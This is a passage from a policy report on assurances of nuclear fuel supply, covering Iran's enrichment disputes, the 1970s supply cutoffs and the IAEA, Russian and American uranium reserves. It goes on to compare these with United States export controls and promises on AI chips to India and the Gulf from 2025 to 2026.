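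Nephew and Clawson, writing that week, explained why it was so hard to agree on a site. A purely financial share in a foreign plant would repeat Eurodif, and Iran would refuse it. Foreigners could instead run a plant inside Iran as a "black box", with Iranians kept away from the technology, but the government could seize the plant or hold its foreign staff hostage. The host government would still control a jointly owned plant, as at Eurodif, so there is good reason to doubt that a consortium alone could have ended the dispute.

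Iran never gave a final answer. Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed them on 21 June.

### After the strikes and the war

Iran was at first more flexible after the strikes. Its UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, said in late June that Iran could send its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent abroad in return for natural uranium concentrate. Iran International's *Iran says open to transferring highly enriched uranium abroad* (2025) also reported that he had no objection in principle to limiting enrichment to a consortium inside Iran. That was a larger concession than any Iran had made before the bombing, although the plant would stay in Iran.

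Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said in November 2025 that Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere (Shelton, 2025, *Iran foreign minister says Tehran not enriching uranium*). The bombing had stopped enrichment, at least for a time, which no supply offer had achieved, but it had not changed Iran's position on its right to enrich. In December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told students that Iran could not make nuclear fuel without enrichment.

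Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war continued until a ceasefire on 8 April. Nine days later Baghaei contradicted Trump by saying that Iran's enriched uranium would not go "anywhere", according to Arab News' *Iran says its enriched uranium ‘not going to be transferred’* (2026). Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June. The draft described by AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) required Iran at least to dilute the uranium. In exchange, Washington would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. The 60 days set aside for a final agreement ended on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

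Since then, the talks have focused more on the existing stockpile than on future fuel supply. In late October mediators had a draft that would move the highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country or reduce it, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). On 5 November Iran sent its own proposal through Qatar, but said it would discuss the plan only after Washington had met seven demands, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reported. Ten days later Baghaei said that Iran would neither suspend nor reduce enrichment for a deal. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile.

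On 5 December Araghchi said that diplomacy was still possible if the Americans were serious, and that the June memorandum could serve as its basis. The consortium would be even harder to revive now, because its proposed members include countries in a region where Iran has fired missiles and drones at American bases.

### The fuel that did arrive

Russia agreed in 1995 to complete a reactor at Bushehr on the site that the German builder had left. Under a February 2005 contract, Russia supplies the enriched uranium and takes back the spent fuel. Unlike India at Tarapur, Iran therefore keeps neither the plutonium nor the leverage it brings, which is one reason other governments have tolerated the arrangement.

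In March 2007 the Russian builder of Iran's Bushehr reactor withheld the first load of fuel, saying Iran had fallen behind on payments. Iran denied this. The Security Council was about to tighten sanctions over Iran's enrichment, so a political motive is plausible. Russia delivered the fuel between December 2007 and January 2008. The reactor reached the grid in September 2011, after more delays in construction and testing.

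Russia appears not to have refused a reload since. Its deliveries continued after the UN sanctions of 2010 and the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, also has contracts to fuel two more reactors, one under construction and one in planning. In September 2025, three months after the strikes, Araghchi explained the procedure for replacing Bushehr's fuel, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's nuclear materials 'Under rubble of attacks', Foreign Minister claims*.

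The 2026 war interrupted the work, but Russia did not choose to withhold anything. Rosatom had 639 people at the site before the attacks and evacuated them in groups through Armenia, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rosatom*. By 10 August, 25 Russian specialists were there, and 135 had returned by 11 October. In mid-November the company planned to raise the number to 300. Most of the first staff to return were there for construction, but on 31 August Rosatom was preparing another group to service the working reactor. Iran therefore needs Russian engineers as well as Russian fuel, and domestic centrifuges would not replace the engineers.

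### Did Eurodif lead Iran to enrich?

*The US and the Iranian Nuclear Impasse* (2006), published by MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East, supports the view that broken supply promises pushed Iran toward enriching its own uranium. In this account, Iran under President Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani first tried to buy fuel, and looked for enrichment equipment only after the German builder would not return to Bushehr and Eurodif would not deliver. Iran had more reason for distrust after Russia held back Bushehr's first load of fuel, France set hard conditions on fuel for the Tehran reactor, and Washington abandoned the 2015 deal. A government with that history could reasonably want a reserve under its own control, even an expensive one.

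France's refusal to deliver cannot have started Iran's enrichment programme. The programme began in 1985, eighteen years before 2003, and France refused six years later, in 1991. In 1985 Iran had no working power reactor and was still being sued for refusing Eurodif's uranium. By then France had frozen Iran's loan and the German builder had left. Both were real grievances, but neither showed that Iran could not buy fuel.

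Iran had other motives for enrichment at the time. It was at war with Iraq, which had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops, and according to the Stimson Center's commentary, fear of an Iraqi nuclear bomb led Iran to buy centrifuges from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan. Iran's interest in enrichment also predated its disputes with suppliers. According to the same commentary, the Shah had wanted to make fuel at home until Washington persuaded him to import it.

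The refusal could still have encouraged Iran to expand. BASIC reports that Iran received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge in 1994 and worked on it in 1999 and 2000. Soltanieh told Meier that Iran did nothing with that design between about 1995 and 2002 because it had not yet mastered the simpler machine. In both accounts, progress was slow for a country that had supposedly just learned it could not buy fuel.

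Iran's need for home-made fuel is also very small. In July 2025 the Arms Control Association called it "near-zero", since Russia fuels Bushehr and had delivered fuel for the Tehran reactor that May. By June 2025 Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which neither reactor uses and which would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The association thinks Iran probably wants enrichment as leverage in case Washington breaks another deal, or to keep open the option of a weapon. The first motive is also a kind of distrust, but of American promises about sanctions, and it has little to do with fuel.

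Iran's concealment is harder to explain by distrust of suppliers. Zarif's excuse works for hiding purchases abroad, which a hostile government could have blocked, but not for hiding experiments with nuclear material that Iran's safeguards agreement required it to report to the IAEA. In 2009 Iran also disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom, years after the first had become public. Fear of air attack better explains why Iran built Fordow inside a mountain, and Israel and the United States did later bomb Iran's plants.

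In October 2009, Mottaki said Iran would go on enriching uranium and that this was "not linked to buying fuel from abroad", Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He may have meant only that Iran would not give up enrichment in exchange for foreign fuel, but a government that enriched only because it feared a cutoff would have had good reason to link the two.

The five-year fuel reserve offered in 2006 came closest to testing whether Iran mainly feared a cutoff or wanted the enrichment technology itself. A buyer worried only about interruption should have found it attractive, because five years is long enough to find another supplier. Iran did not accept it. But the offer required Iran to suspend enrichment first, and France was among the governments making it, so a distrustful buyer might also have refused. No offer has yet removed the fear of a cutoff without also asking Iran to give up or suspend the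 technology, so it is impossible to tell from Iran's refusals alone which motive was stronger.

Iran would likely have sought enrichment even without the Eurodif dispute, given the chronology, the 60 per cent uranium and the secrecy. The dispute probably has more effect on where Iran will accept an enrichment plant, because a negotiator who agreed to a share in a plant abroad would have to explain at home why it would end differently from Eurodif.

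## Other fuel interruptions and the reserves set up against them

Buyers in Europe, Japan, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa also had trouble getting nuclear fuel from the United States or Canada in the 1970s. These interruptions are less well known than Tarapur and Eurodif, but they give a better idea of which buyers a supplier is likely to cut off.

### The interruptions of the 1970s

In mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which sold nearly all the uranium enrichment available outside the communist countries, stopped signing new contracts because its plants had no capacity left. It also told some foreign customers that contracts they had already signed were now only conditional. This was not the result of a political dispute, and no reactor went without fuel, but customers started looking for other suppliers. In 1975 Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for reactors along with enrichment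 and reprocessing technology.

Arms Control Wonk's *Fuel Assurance* (2008) quotes a 1979 study by Thomas Neff and Henry Jacoby of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who concluded that American changes in enrichment contracts had sped up other countries' plans to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. Eurodif's partners had founded it some months before the closure, which gave them another reason to continue.

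Canada stopped shipping uranium to the European Community and Japan at the start of 1977. Since India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian reactor, it had demanded stricter terms from all its customers, including a veto over reprocessing. Shipments resumed in early 1978, once the Europeans and Japanese had accepted new terms. Utilities drew on their stocks in the meantime, and no reactor appears to have closed. Canada had also stopped fuelling Pakistan's reactor at Karachi at the end of 1976. That reactor ran on natural uranium, and by 1980 Pakistan was making its own fuel.

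South Africa is the closest example of a country enriching its own reactor fuel because of a cutoff. The United States had supplied highly enriched uranium for South Africa's SAFARI-1 research reactor and had agreed to enrich uranium for two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town. It then held back the research fuel, and by 1980 one application had waited five years for a decision. The NNPA also blocked the Koeberg fuel because South Africa refused full-scope safeguards.

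South Africa bought Koeberg's first fuel in Europe and made fuel for SAFARI-1 at a pilot enrichment plant, which also produced the uranium for the country's six bombs. It had started building that plant before the Americans stopped deliveries, so the cutoff was not the reason for building it. But South Africa also built a second, larger plant to fuel Koeberg, whose enriched uranium could not compete on price, and closed it in 1995. A secure foreign supply would have removed most of the reason for the second plant.

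### How often suppliers break their promises

There seems to be no published count of how often governments have kept fuel contracts or interrupted them for political reasons, but a rough estimate is possible. About 400 power reactors have been running worldwide since the late 1980s. If each refuels every 18 months, operators load new fuel about 270 times a year, or more than 9,000 times in 35 years. Even if only a third of that fuel came from abroad, suppliers made about 3,000 foreign deliveries. Only a handful of political interruptions are known from that period, even counting doubtful ones such as Russia's delay at Bushehr in 2007. The failure rate per delivery is therefore well below 1 per cent.

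That average is a poor guide for a buyer in dispute with its supplier. India, Pakistan and South Africa all refused full-scope safeguards, and all three lost a supplier. Andrew Grotto wrote the Arms Control Wonk article after hearing several American experts claim that there had never been a real problem with fuel assurance. He thought the 1970s proved them wrong, and that a country's confidence in the market depends mostly on its wider political and economic relations with the main suppliers. The cases above support his view.

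The enrichment market is no less concentrated than it was in 2010. Four companies now hold more than 99 per cent of capacity, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. A buyer's own government can also interrupt supply. Congress banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium from 11 August 2024, in a year when Russia met about a fifth of American demand. The Department of Energy can grant waivers until the end of 2027, and has given them to the fuel company Centrus for deliveries already promised to utilities.

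### The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a uranium reserve that the IAEA would own, on condition that the agency raised another $100 million. Its board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). The other contributions, as listed by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, were:

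- $49 million from the United States
- 24.4 million euros from the European Union
- $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates
- $5 million from Norway
- $400,000 from Kazakhstan, which also contributed in kind as the host.

In 2015 the IAEA estimated that the bank would cost $150 million, including the uranium and the first ten years of operation, The Express Tribune reported. Kazakhstan's state uranium company and France's Orano, the successor to Eurodif's parent company Areva, won the tender to fill it. Their uranium arrived in October and December 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan.

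The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about one full core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. By Holdren's figure, such a reactor needs 20 tonnes a year, so the bank could keep one refuelled for four and a half years.

A buyer must meet five conditions, which the IAEA sets out as follows:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant.
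2. The country cannot get the uranium from the market, another government or any other source.
3. The agency's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material.
4. The Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards issue in that country.
5. The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency's name for full-scope safeguards.

The board approved these conditions in advance, and the agency's director general decides whether a request meets them. The board gets reports on the case but does not vote on the release. An earlier draft, which the Carnegie Endowment (2009) examined, limited the bank to disruptions with no technical or commercial cause. The final wording is broader, so a buyer need not prove that its supplier had a political motive.

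The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only as power reactor fuel, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train to a factory that can make the uranium into fuel. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed a transit agreement with Russia, and later made one with China.

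Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warn in *Redundancy of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Fabrication Market* that a reserve may be of limited use without spare capacity to make fuel assemblies.

### The Russian and American reserves

Russia's reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, opened on 1 December 2010. It holds 120 tonnes, worth about $250 million, and Russia paid for all of it. In *From Theory to Reality*, Cole Harvey of the James Martin Center calls this enough for two full loads of a large reactor. But he also describes the 120 tonnes as uranium hexafluoride, which would contain only about 81 tonnes of uranium, nearer to one load.

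The IAEA's director general decides on releases from Angarsk too. Russia then transfers the uranium to the agency, which passes it to the buyer. Buyers need a comprehensive safeguards agreement, as they do for the bank in Kazakhstan. The arrangement would work well if another country had cut off the buyer. If Russia had done so, it would have to hand over uranium from its own territory to a country it was trying to pressure. Nobody could force it to deliver, although refusing would break its promise to the IAEA, which is more embarrassing than breaking a promise to one customer.

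Angarsk also has an International Uranium Enrichment Center, a separate company that sells enrichment to its shareholders on preferential terms. Harvey reports that Russia owned 80 per cent and would always keep a majority, while Kazakh and Ukrainian companies held 10 per cent each. The foreign shareholders get dividends and fuel, but one government keeps control of the plant, much as at Eurodif.

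The American Assured Fuel Supply is the largest of the three reserves, at about 230 tonnes. The Department of Energy made it by diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, and estimated that it would provide six reloads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2011), the department sells only to American companies or individuals, who may then supply a foreign reactor. That supplier needs an NRC export licence, the State Department must agree, and the foreign buyer must have "good nonproliferation credentials". A 2023 law in the U.S. Code required the department to refill and expand the reserve for both domestic and foreign buyers.

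A foreign customer could use this American reserve if Russia or a European supplier failed to deliver, but it would not protect against a cutoff by Washington. A sale from the reserve would need a licence from the NRC under the same law that applied to India's uranium, which the NRC held up and Congress then fought over.

Britain proposed a guarantee that needs no stockpile. Supplier governments would promise in advance to license exports whenever the IAEA found that the buyer had met its obligations. The IAEA's board approved the idea in March 2011. In the IAEA's draft agreement, the supplier promises not to interrupt deliveries or make demands beyond compliance with its international obligations and "published export licensing standards". Unless such an agreement froze those standards on the day of signature, a legislature could change them later, as Congress did with the NNPA in 1978.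 Harvey adds that no court could punish a supplier for breaking its promise.

### Applying the conditions to India and Iran

The table applies the IAEA bank's conditions to India in 1980, when its licences were held up in Washington, and to Iran in 1991, when France refused to supply uranium.

| Condition | India, 1980 | Iran, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted supply to a power plant | Met | Not met: no working power reactor |
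| No other source | Doubtful: the Soviet Union had reportedly offered fuel | Untested |
| No diversion of declared material | Probably met | Probably met |
| No safeguards issue before the board | Probably met | Probably met |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Not met | Met |

India would have failed the last condition, which is essentially what the NNPA demanded, so the IAEA would have had to refuse the fuel for the same reason the Americans did. Even if India had qualified, it would have had to accept the agency's veto on reprocessing, and it was already resisting an American one.

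The third condition is less of an obstacle than it looks. The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from a reactor outside IAEA safeguards, so India had not diverted declared material, although Senator Ribicoff complained at the U.S. Senate hearings that it had not fully cooperated with international inspections. India still has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it could not use the bank today, but the strategic reserve it negotiated with Washington does not require one.

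In 1991 Iran had the right safeguards agreement but no reactor to fuel. It would probably have met the third condition even though it had been secretly working on enrichment since 1985, because that condition covers only declared material. The bank would not have helped with Iran's later complaints either. By the time Russia held back Bushehr's first fuel in 2007, the IAEA's board had already reported Iran to the Security Council. The Tehran research reactor needed uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, but the bank supplies only power reactors, with uranium below 5 per cent.

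In May 2026 Kazakhstan signalled that it was willing to store Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

The bank would have done little to help in the other interruptions of the 1970s. South Africa, like India, would have failed the safeguards condition. The order-book closure of 1974 affected fuel for future reactors, in quantities far larger than the bank's 90 tonnes. The Europeans and Japanese whom Canada cut off in 1977 had the strongest claim to help, but they would not have needed the bank because they had stocks and could buy uranium from other countries.

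The IAEA's fuel bank is most useful to a country in good standing with the agency that has quarrelled with its supplier over an unrelated matter, such as a war or trade dispute, and cannot buy elsewhere. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, doubted that such a country existed. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said nobody had explained how governments would deny fuel to a country meeting its commitments and then supply that country through the IAEA.

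Ritch goes a little too far, because the agency owns the uranium and the director general can release it without asking the governments behind the cutoff. But those governments may sit on the board, and an open safeguards case there is enough to disqualify a buyer. Harvey answers that a majority of the board's 35 members could throw out a false accusation. That protection is weaker for countries with few friends, which are also more likely to need the bank.

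### Whether an unused reserve still works

As of December 2026, there is no public record of any of the three reserves releasing uranium to a buyer whose supply had failed. The Ulba plant has said that nobody has asked for the IAEA's uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

A reserve can deter cutoffs without releasing any uranium. A cutoff gives a supplier leverage only if the buyer has nowhere else to go, so a supplier has less reason to attempt one if it knows the buyer can turn to the IAEA. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in much the same way, since savers who know their money is safe do not rush to withdraw it. A release would also embarrass the supplier, because the IAEA's director general would first have to find that the buyer had a clean safeguards record.

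The argument is sound for buyers that qualify, but little evidence shows that the reserves have deterred anyone. No supplier seems to have cut off an eligible buyer since 2010, but suppliers rarely did so before then either. The bank's size also limits what it can deter. A country with ten large reactors could refuel all of them from the bank for about five months, and a supplier could wait until that fuel ran out.

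The reserves were also meant to persuade countries not to enrich uranium themselves. The U.S. National Academies and their Russian counterpart expected only a modest effect, because the market already provided strong assurance of supply and countries had other motives for enriching. Many developing countries also feared that such schemes would lead to limits on their right to enrich. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009, a year before the IAEA's board approved the bank. It had pledged $10 million to the bank by then, so the prospect of a reserve may have made the decision a little easier.

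## AI chips: American caps and promises since 2025

AI chips have no international reserve like the IAEA's fuel bank, and a buyer that Washington cut off would struggle to find another seller. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American export law also applies to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, such as those Nvidia orders from Taiwan. Until 2025 Washington used this power mainly to keep chips from China. Since then it has also made rules and promises for friendly buyers, including India.

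### The caps of January 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. The rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would require a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country unless an exception applied.

Companies based in 18 close partners, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying chips almost freely. China, the other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau would normally get nothing. All other countries faced caps. India was in this middle group, and The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also named the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Israel and Switzerland.

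The bureau set the caps in "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated the national cap with 50,000 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 points per chip, the rate used to calculate the last column of this table.

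| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Limit in points | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after the government gives Washington security assurances | Up to 1,580 million for the whole country | 100,000 |
| Approved national data-centre company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

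Chips for an approved company did not count against the national cap. To be approved, a company had to meet American standards for protecting data and chips, and satisfy officials about its owners, staff and suppliers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). If one firm owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. Approved companies still had limits of their own, which the bureau set about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

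Cloud companies based in the United States or the 18 partners could apply for a more generous status that let them put up to 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-group country, which the White House thought would often mean hundreds of thousands of chips. India could therefore have hosted far more compute belonging to Microsoft or Google than an ordinary Indian buyer could have owned. The rule pushed countries like India towards renting, the form of access a supplier can stop most quickly.

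The rule promised little about the future. An ordinary licence would last one year, and the bureau set numerical limits only through 2027, calling them a three-year roadmap meant to give industry predictability.

### Four months later

Exporters did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) states that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement at a later date.

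This was good news for India, whose cap was removed before it had blocked any orders. But the same agency had issued the three-year roadmap and abandoned it within four months, without a vote in Congress. Companies that had begun working towards approved status gained nothing from that work.

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months, and buyers could not be sure which parts still mattered. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance on chips for companies with Chinese parents, explaining that these chips had needed a licence before the rule and still did. "Bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", so the bureau could later order them to stop. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator.

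### The AI exports programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The department opened applications in April 2026 with the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Groups of companies could propose a package covering hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware by value, and no member could come from a "country of concern". In exceptional cases a foreign company could supply the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country. The agency had received 78 applications by July, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

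American diplomats will offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers, and officials may speed up licence reviews for them, but the programme guarantees buyers nothing. Under the call for proposals, selection does not guarantee an export licence, financing or any other federal support, and sellers receive benefits only when American officials judge those benefits to be in the national interest. The call does not specify how long a selected package keeps its status, and the department can change or end the call at any time.

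A government that buys one of these packages would depend on its commercial contract and the export rules in force at each delivery. Before the NNPA, India at least had a treaty backing its contract.

### Licences for the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia got firmer commitments. In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's leaders announced a partnership under which Washington would "facilitate" a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster (the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*). That November, the department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

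On the bureau's scale, these chips are more than twice as powerful as the ones used to set the 2025 caps. G42's approval alone therefore exceeded the 790 million points that the Diffusion Rule had allowed for ordinary licences in the whole UAE through 2027.

The approvals depend on each company meeting security and reporting requirements, so Washington would have grounds to stop deliveries if either were found not to have met them. They also set only upper limits. G42, for example, may buy up to 35,000 chips, but nobody has promised to sell it a specific number by a specific date.

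The Abu Dhabi campus gives the UAE less control over compute than its size suggests. G42 will build it, but the American and Emirati governments have reserved its compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the Commerce Department. A source told The National that "approved UAE entities" would have access to the chips they needed, but Washington has a say in which entities are approved.

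In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export-control category for its most trusted partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Countries in that group have usually not faced the licence requirements that applied to the Gulf. This is the best legal position from any of the 2025 and 2026 arrangements, but it is still only an entry in a regulation. In November the bureau listed "downgrading the country's status" among the penalties for governments that tolerate evasion of its rules.

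The UAE's better protection may be its money and its American tenants. The embassy speaks of Emirati investment of hundreds of billions of dollars in both countries' AI industries. If American cloud companies fill the campus, a cutoff would also stop their machines. India had no such leverage at Tarapur, where the United States lost little by stopping fuel supplies.

### What India got in February 2026

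India received its assurances on chips in two documents that month. The first, the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), is a framework for an interim trade deal. According to its one sentence on chips, the two countries "will significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that trains most AI models.

The sentence has no quantity, price or date, and no commitment to grant licences. India's side of the bargain is more precise. India agreed to end import licensing procedures that delay or limit purchases of American computer equipment, and said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including coking coal, aircraft and technology products. It also agreed to work with Washington on export controls, which gives the United States a way to ask India to enforce American restrictions.

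If either country changes the agreed tariffs, the other may modify its commitments. A tariff dispute over steel or almonds could therefore let Washington drop its commitment on GPUs. This provision matters little in practice, because either government could fail to "significantly increase" trade for many reasons without anyone being able to prove a breach.

The Indian government's copy, the Press Information Bureau's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), has the same wording. The sentence was too vague to cause a disagreement like the one the two governments had over the nuclear fuel guarantees in 2008.

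On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. Roy's Associated Press report, *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026), placed the signing in a period of improving relations. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said at the ceremony that its members "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

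He was probably thinking of China's hold over critical minerals, but the phrase also describes what a buyer of American chips might fear. Members join by signing a declaration that calls reliable supply chains indispensable to their economic security. The declaration states a shared principle but sets no delivery schedule and no procedure for when one member cuts off another. The 2007 nuclear agreement at least provided for a meeting of friendly suppliers.

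After the Diffusion Rule ended, Indian companies could import advanced chips without a licence because no American rule required one. Their access does not depend on either document, and it is better than the rule would have given them, but they have no promise that it will last.

### The tightening of 2026

In August, news reports described a State Department letter telling partner countries that they could not join both American and Chinese AI initiatives. A letter cannot amend the export regulations, so it did not by itself cancel any licences or affect chips already delivered. But officials can apply such a condition without changing any published rule when they decide who benefits from the exports programme and who gets discretionary licences. The demand is awkward for India, which belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies alongside China.

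The second condition is legally binding under a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It targets Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips and instead rent them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The bureau reviews applications case by case, and it exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

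The threshold is 12 million points, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 of the chips used to set the 2025 caps, or fewer of today's chips. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count together.

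This rule did change the terms for buyers that already had their chips. It covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on a Chinese one. An operator that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called the bureau's claims about the legality of past arrangements of this kind significant but contestable.

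The bureau can penalize an operator by refusing its next chip order. That threat is strong for a cloud company that must keep up with its competitors, but weak for an owner content with the chips it has.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are too likely to pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Local owners can keep using their chips but now need American permission to sell or otherwise transfer them, even within the same country.

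India is not on the list, but the commerce secretary can add any country without a vote after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign buyer with good relations at the export-control agency may therefore find that other officials write the rules.

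### The American case for conditions

Both administrations have argued that unconditional sales would arm rivals. The White House warned in a 2025 fact sheet that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. The bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no restrictions. Controls on China would fail if anyone in a third country could buy the same chips and resell them or rent them out.

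This is a good argument for checking who uses the chips, but a weaker one for capping a whole country's purchases, because a cap limits honest buyers as much as smugglers. Defenders of the cap can reply that checks sometimes fail, and a cap limits how much can leak when they do. They can add that the low national cap gave companies a reason to accept security standards, since approved companies got a much larger allowance.

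Another of the Biden administration's aims, according to the fact sheet, was "keeping frontier training at home". The bureau wanted approved companies in the middle group to stay about a year behind. A foreign government might accept inspections to prevent smuggling, but it has little reason to accept a permanent delay for its own AI companies. The November 2026 rule is easier to defend to partners because it concerns what Chinese customers can do with the chips and does not limit the size of India's or France's own AI industry.

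### How India is responding

In March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission set out to make at least 10,000 GPUs available to Indian researchers and start-ups. The government selects private providers by tender and pays part of the users' bills, but does not own the chips. By the end of 2025 the scheme covered more than 38,000 processors, at an average price of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour.

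If the Diffusion Rule had survived, a scheme of that size could have used up much of India's ordinary cap, unless the providers had won approved status or bought in small lots. The chips give India some reserve, but they soon become outdated, so it cannot stockpile enough for decades, which the nuclear agreement lets it do with uranium. The providers have bought from several companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which protects India against a shortage at any one of them. But all of those companies are American, so buying from several does not protect India against American export restrictions.

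A home-grown chip would help more, but it is a long way off. In early 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and information technology minister, said that India would have its own GPU within three to five years. Manufacturing one will be harder than designing it. The large chip factory that Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat, with a Taiwanese partner, will start with 28-nanometre technology, which dates from around 2011 and is several generations too old for a competitive AI chip. An Indian design would probably have to be made in a foreign factory that uses American technology, so American export law would apply to the chips. The November rule also made it harder for factories to ship advanced chips for designers in countries that need a licence. If the commerce secretary added India to those countries, Indian companies would have trouble both buying American chips and getting their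 own made.

India is meanwhile inviting more American-owned compute. Google announced a $15 billion AI centre at Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and the February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. These projects add capacity on Indian soil and make sense as investment, but they do little for India's independence, because the American owners decide who may use the capacity and must obey American orders.

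Models are where India can reduce its dependence fastest. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model with downloadable weights, Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers, which would keep users' data in the country. The same week, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers. In February 2026, the Indian start-up Sarvam released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch with chips from the IndiaAI scheme. The cutoff of hosted models in June 2026 gave buyers everywhere another reason to want to hold model weights themselves.

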